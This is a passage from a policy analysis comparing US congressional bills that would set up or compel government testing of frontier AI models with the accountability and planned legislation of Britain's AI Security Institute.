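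The bill would not have protected Burns from dismissal, because it sets no term for the director and no limit on the reasons for dismissal. An administration could still remove a director it disliked after four days, as happened to Burns. Congress could allow dismissal only for misconduct or neglect, but in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar rule for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders. The Court left more room for protecting officials with limited duties, and a director who can only test models and give advice might qualify.

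The bill also would not have ensured that the reports continued, because it says the director "may" publish an evaluation, and the people above him could still persuade him not to. If Congress wrote "shall" and set a deadline, a court could order publication, because judges can compel a specific action that a statute requires. A plaintiff would have to show that the delay had harmed them, but in 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that voters could sue when denied information that a statute required to be public. Congress would need to include an exception for results that could help an attacker.

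The bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the 2026 appropriation. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called the figure insufficient and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Transformer reports that a House rule caps the amount new bills can authorise, currently at $20 million for this purpose.

To attract specialists, the bill would let the centre hire up to 15 people outside the normal pay scales, with salaries capped at the vice president's. That would help, but leading AI companies can easily pay more. Obernolte also offered, then withdrew, an amendment to remove the 15-person limit.

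The bill allows, but does not require, the Secretary to study whether to move the centre out of NIST. According to Transformer, some members have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Pentagon, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is to promote business. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June.

An earlier bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, also had support from both parties. Four senators introduced it in April 2024. It would have established the original institute in law within NIST to develop voluntary standards, and created sites for testing models with the national laboratories. It would not have let the institute require anyone to hand over a model. A Senate committee approved the bill in July 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

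### Bills that would compel developers

The largest proposal is *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte released in June with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would put the centre into law, authorise $100 million for it, and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The centre would license and supervise independent organisations that audit developers. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

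The draft would also block state laws on AI development for three years, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. Most Democrats thought this provision too broad, and Transformer judged that it had nearly ended the draft's chances in this Congress. Obernolte and Trahan then began introducing parts of the draft separately.

One part became a U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act*, in July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill would let a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, appointed by the Secretary, write rules and license auditors.

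A developer's duties would depend on its size. A developer would count as large if, over three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it did. If a developer had both revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in development spending, a licensed organisation would also judge whether its plan was good enough.

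A bill described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It would be the first statute to let a federal official halt a model's development on this ground. The risk would be hard to prove, because an official who acted before any harm occurred would have to defend a prediction, probably in court and against a company that knew its model better than the government did.

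If private organisations do the assessing, the centre's own tests may become less important. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing would play once companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is that the government needs its own testers to judge the quality of the private assessments.

In the Senate, Warner's Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061) would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to an advanced model at least 21 days before releasing it. The bill covers models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health (U.S. Senate, 2026). King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that the government could not veto a release or require the developer to fix problems found in testing.

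Warner introduced the bill on 21 July without co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026*. A developer that refused testing would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. A company earning billions might pay the resulting minimum of $3 million for 30 days to avoid a delay. The bill would place a new AI Risk Board in NIST but send the models to the NSA, so federal testing could become compulsory while the centre gained little.

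The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would bypass the Commerce Department and have the Department of Energy set up compulsory testing within 90 days. Companies that refuse would face fines of at least $1 million a day. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* shows no action on the bill since it went to committee in September 2025.

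Warner tried a faster route with another bill on mandatory safety reviews, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. On 29 September 2026 he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate did not vote on the bill's merits, so Warner can try again. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported the same day that talks between the parties on a joint bill had stalled.

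| Proposal | Government body in charge | What a developer would have to do | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | The centre, inside NIST | Nothing, since agreements are voluntary | House committee approved it, June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | The centre, in the Commerce Department but outside NIST | Hire a licensed auditor, if large enough | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
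| FRONTIER Act | A new under secretary of commerce | Publish a plan, hire auditors and obey orders to suspend dangerous work | Introduced, July 2026 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | The original institute, inside NIST | Nothing | Lapsed, January 2025 |
| Secure AI Development Act | The NSA, with a board in NIST | Give access 21 days before release | Introduced, July 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy | Submit to testing | Sent to committee, September 2025 |

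Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Who answers for the British institute

Cabinet Office ministers now answer to Parliament for UK AISI. Members of either house can question them about the institute's tests, and the Public Accounts Committee can question the department's most senior official about its spending. The institute itself has no statutory duty to report to Parliament.

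The institute is also close to the prime minister. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises him on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. Transformer sees these links as a strength because they help the institute's findings reach people who can act on them. American critics object to similar ties at the US centre.

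The two institutes therefore differ less in law than in how politicians have treated them. A British prime minister could remove the director, stop publication or cut the budget with little more formality than the White House needed. UK AISI's larger staff and steadier funding depend on ministers continuing to want them.

### Britain's promised bill

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, the new government said it would seek suitable legislation. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill the next year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund but do not run from day to day. No bill appeared in 2025, and in 2026 Narayan,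 the AI minister, did not rule one out but set no date.

In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee urged the next government to be ready to legislate and to publicly name any developer that refused to give the institute access to its models before release. That month the House of Lords passed a bill from Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, to create an AI authority that would coordinate existing regulators. The bill fell because of the general election, and Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025. Bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's help, but they force ministers to explain their position.

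Parliament could enact either part of Kyle's plan without the other. If it made testing compulsory but left the institute inside a ministry, the institute would have stronger access to models without becoming more independent. If it instead created a separate body with no power to compel testing, that body would be freer to publish bad news but would find it no easier to obtain a model.

A power to compel testing would also have limits. A British law could stop a developer from selling an untested model in Britain, but it could not easily make an American company hand over a model if American export controls forbade the company to share it. The company would probably keep the model out of Britain.

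### Reasons to leave the institutes as they are

The best evidence that institutes can be set up faster without a statute is the comparison with Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious science. The government announced the agency in February 2021, Parliament passed its founding Act a year later, and it formally came into existence in January 2023. UK AISI, which has no founding statute, went from a new taskforce to a permanent institute in about seven months. A government worried about a model due next spring may reasonably prefer the quicker method. But speed is mainly a reason to start without a statute, so it matters less now that both institutes are three years old.

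The argument from trust is that developers share more with a body that cannot punish them. An engineer might describe a safeguard's weak points to a tester who wants to improve it, but say as little as possible to an inspector who could fine the company. A statute can protect this relationship, as H.R. 9363 would by barring governments from using the shared information to regulate. Developers must also trust the politicians above a voluntary institute, and a company that has watched the US centre lose two directors in a few months may hesitate to give it an unreleased model.

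Flexibility is the strongest of the three arguments, at least in Britain. When agents that operate computers became a serious concern, UK AISI could begin testing them without asking Parliament to change the law. A separate statutory body would have only the powers in its Act, so a court could hold agreements outside those powers void, as happened to Allerdale's guarantee. If the Act let the body test "models", lawyers might dispute whether it could pay for tests of a data centre's security. Careful drafting would reduce the risk, for example by adding a power to do anything that supports the body's functions.

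Parliament can protect a body without fixing its work in detail, as the research agency's founding Act does. The Act leaves the choice of projects largely to the agency and prevents ministers from closing it for ten years. H.R. 9363, by contrast, would expire five years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The centre could still sign agreements after expiry under NIST's general contracting powers, but the bill would not protect information that developers shared from then on.
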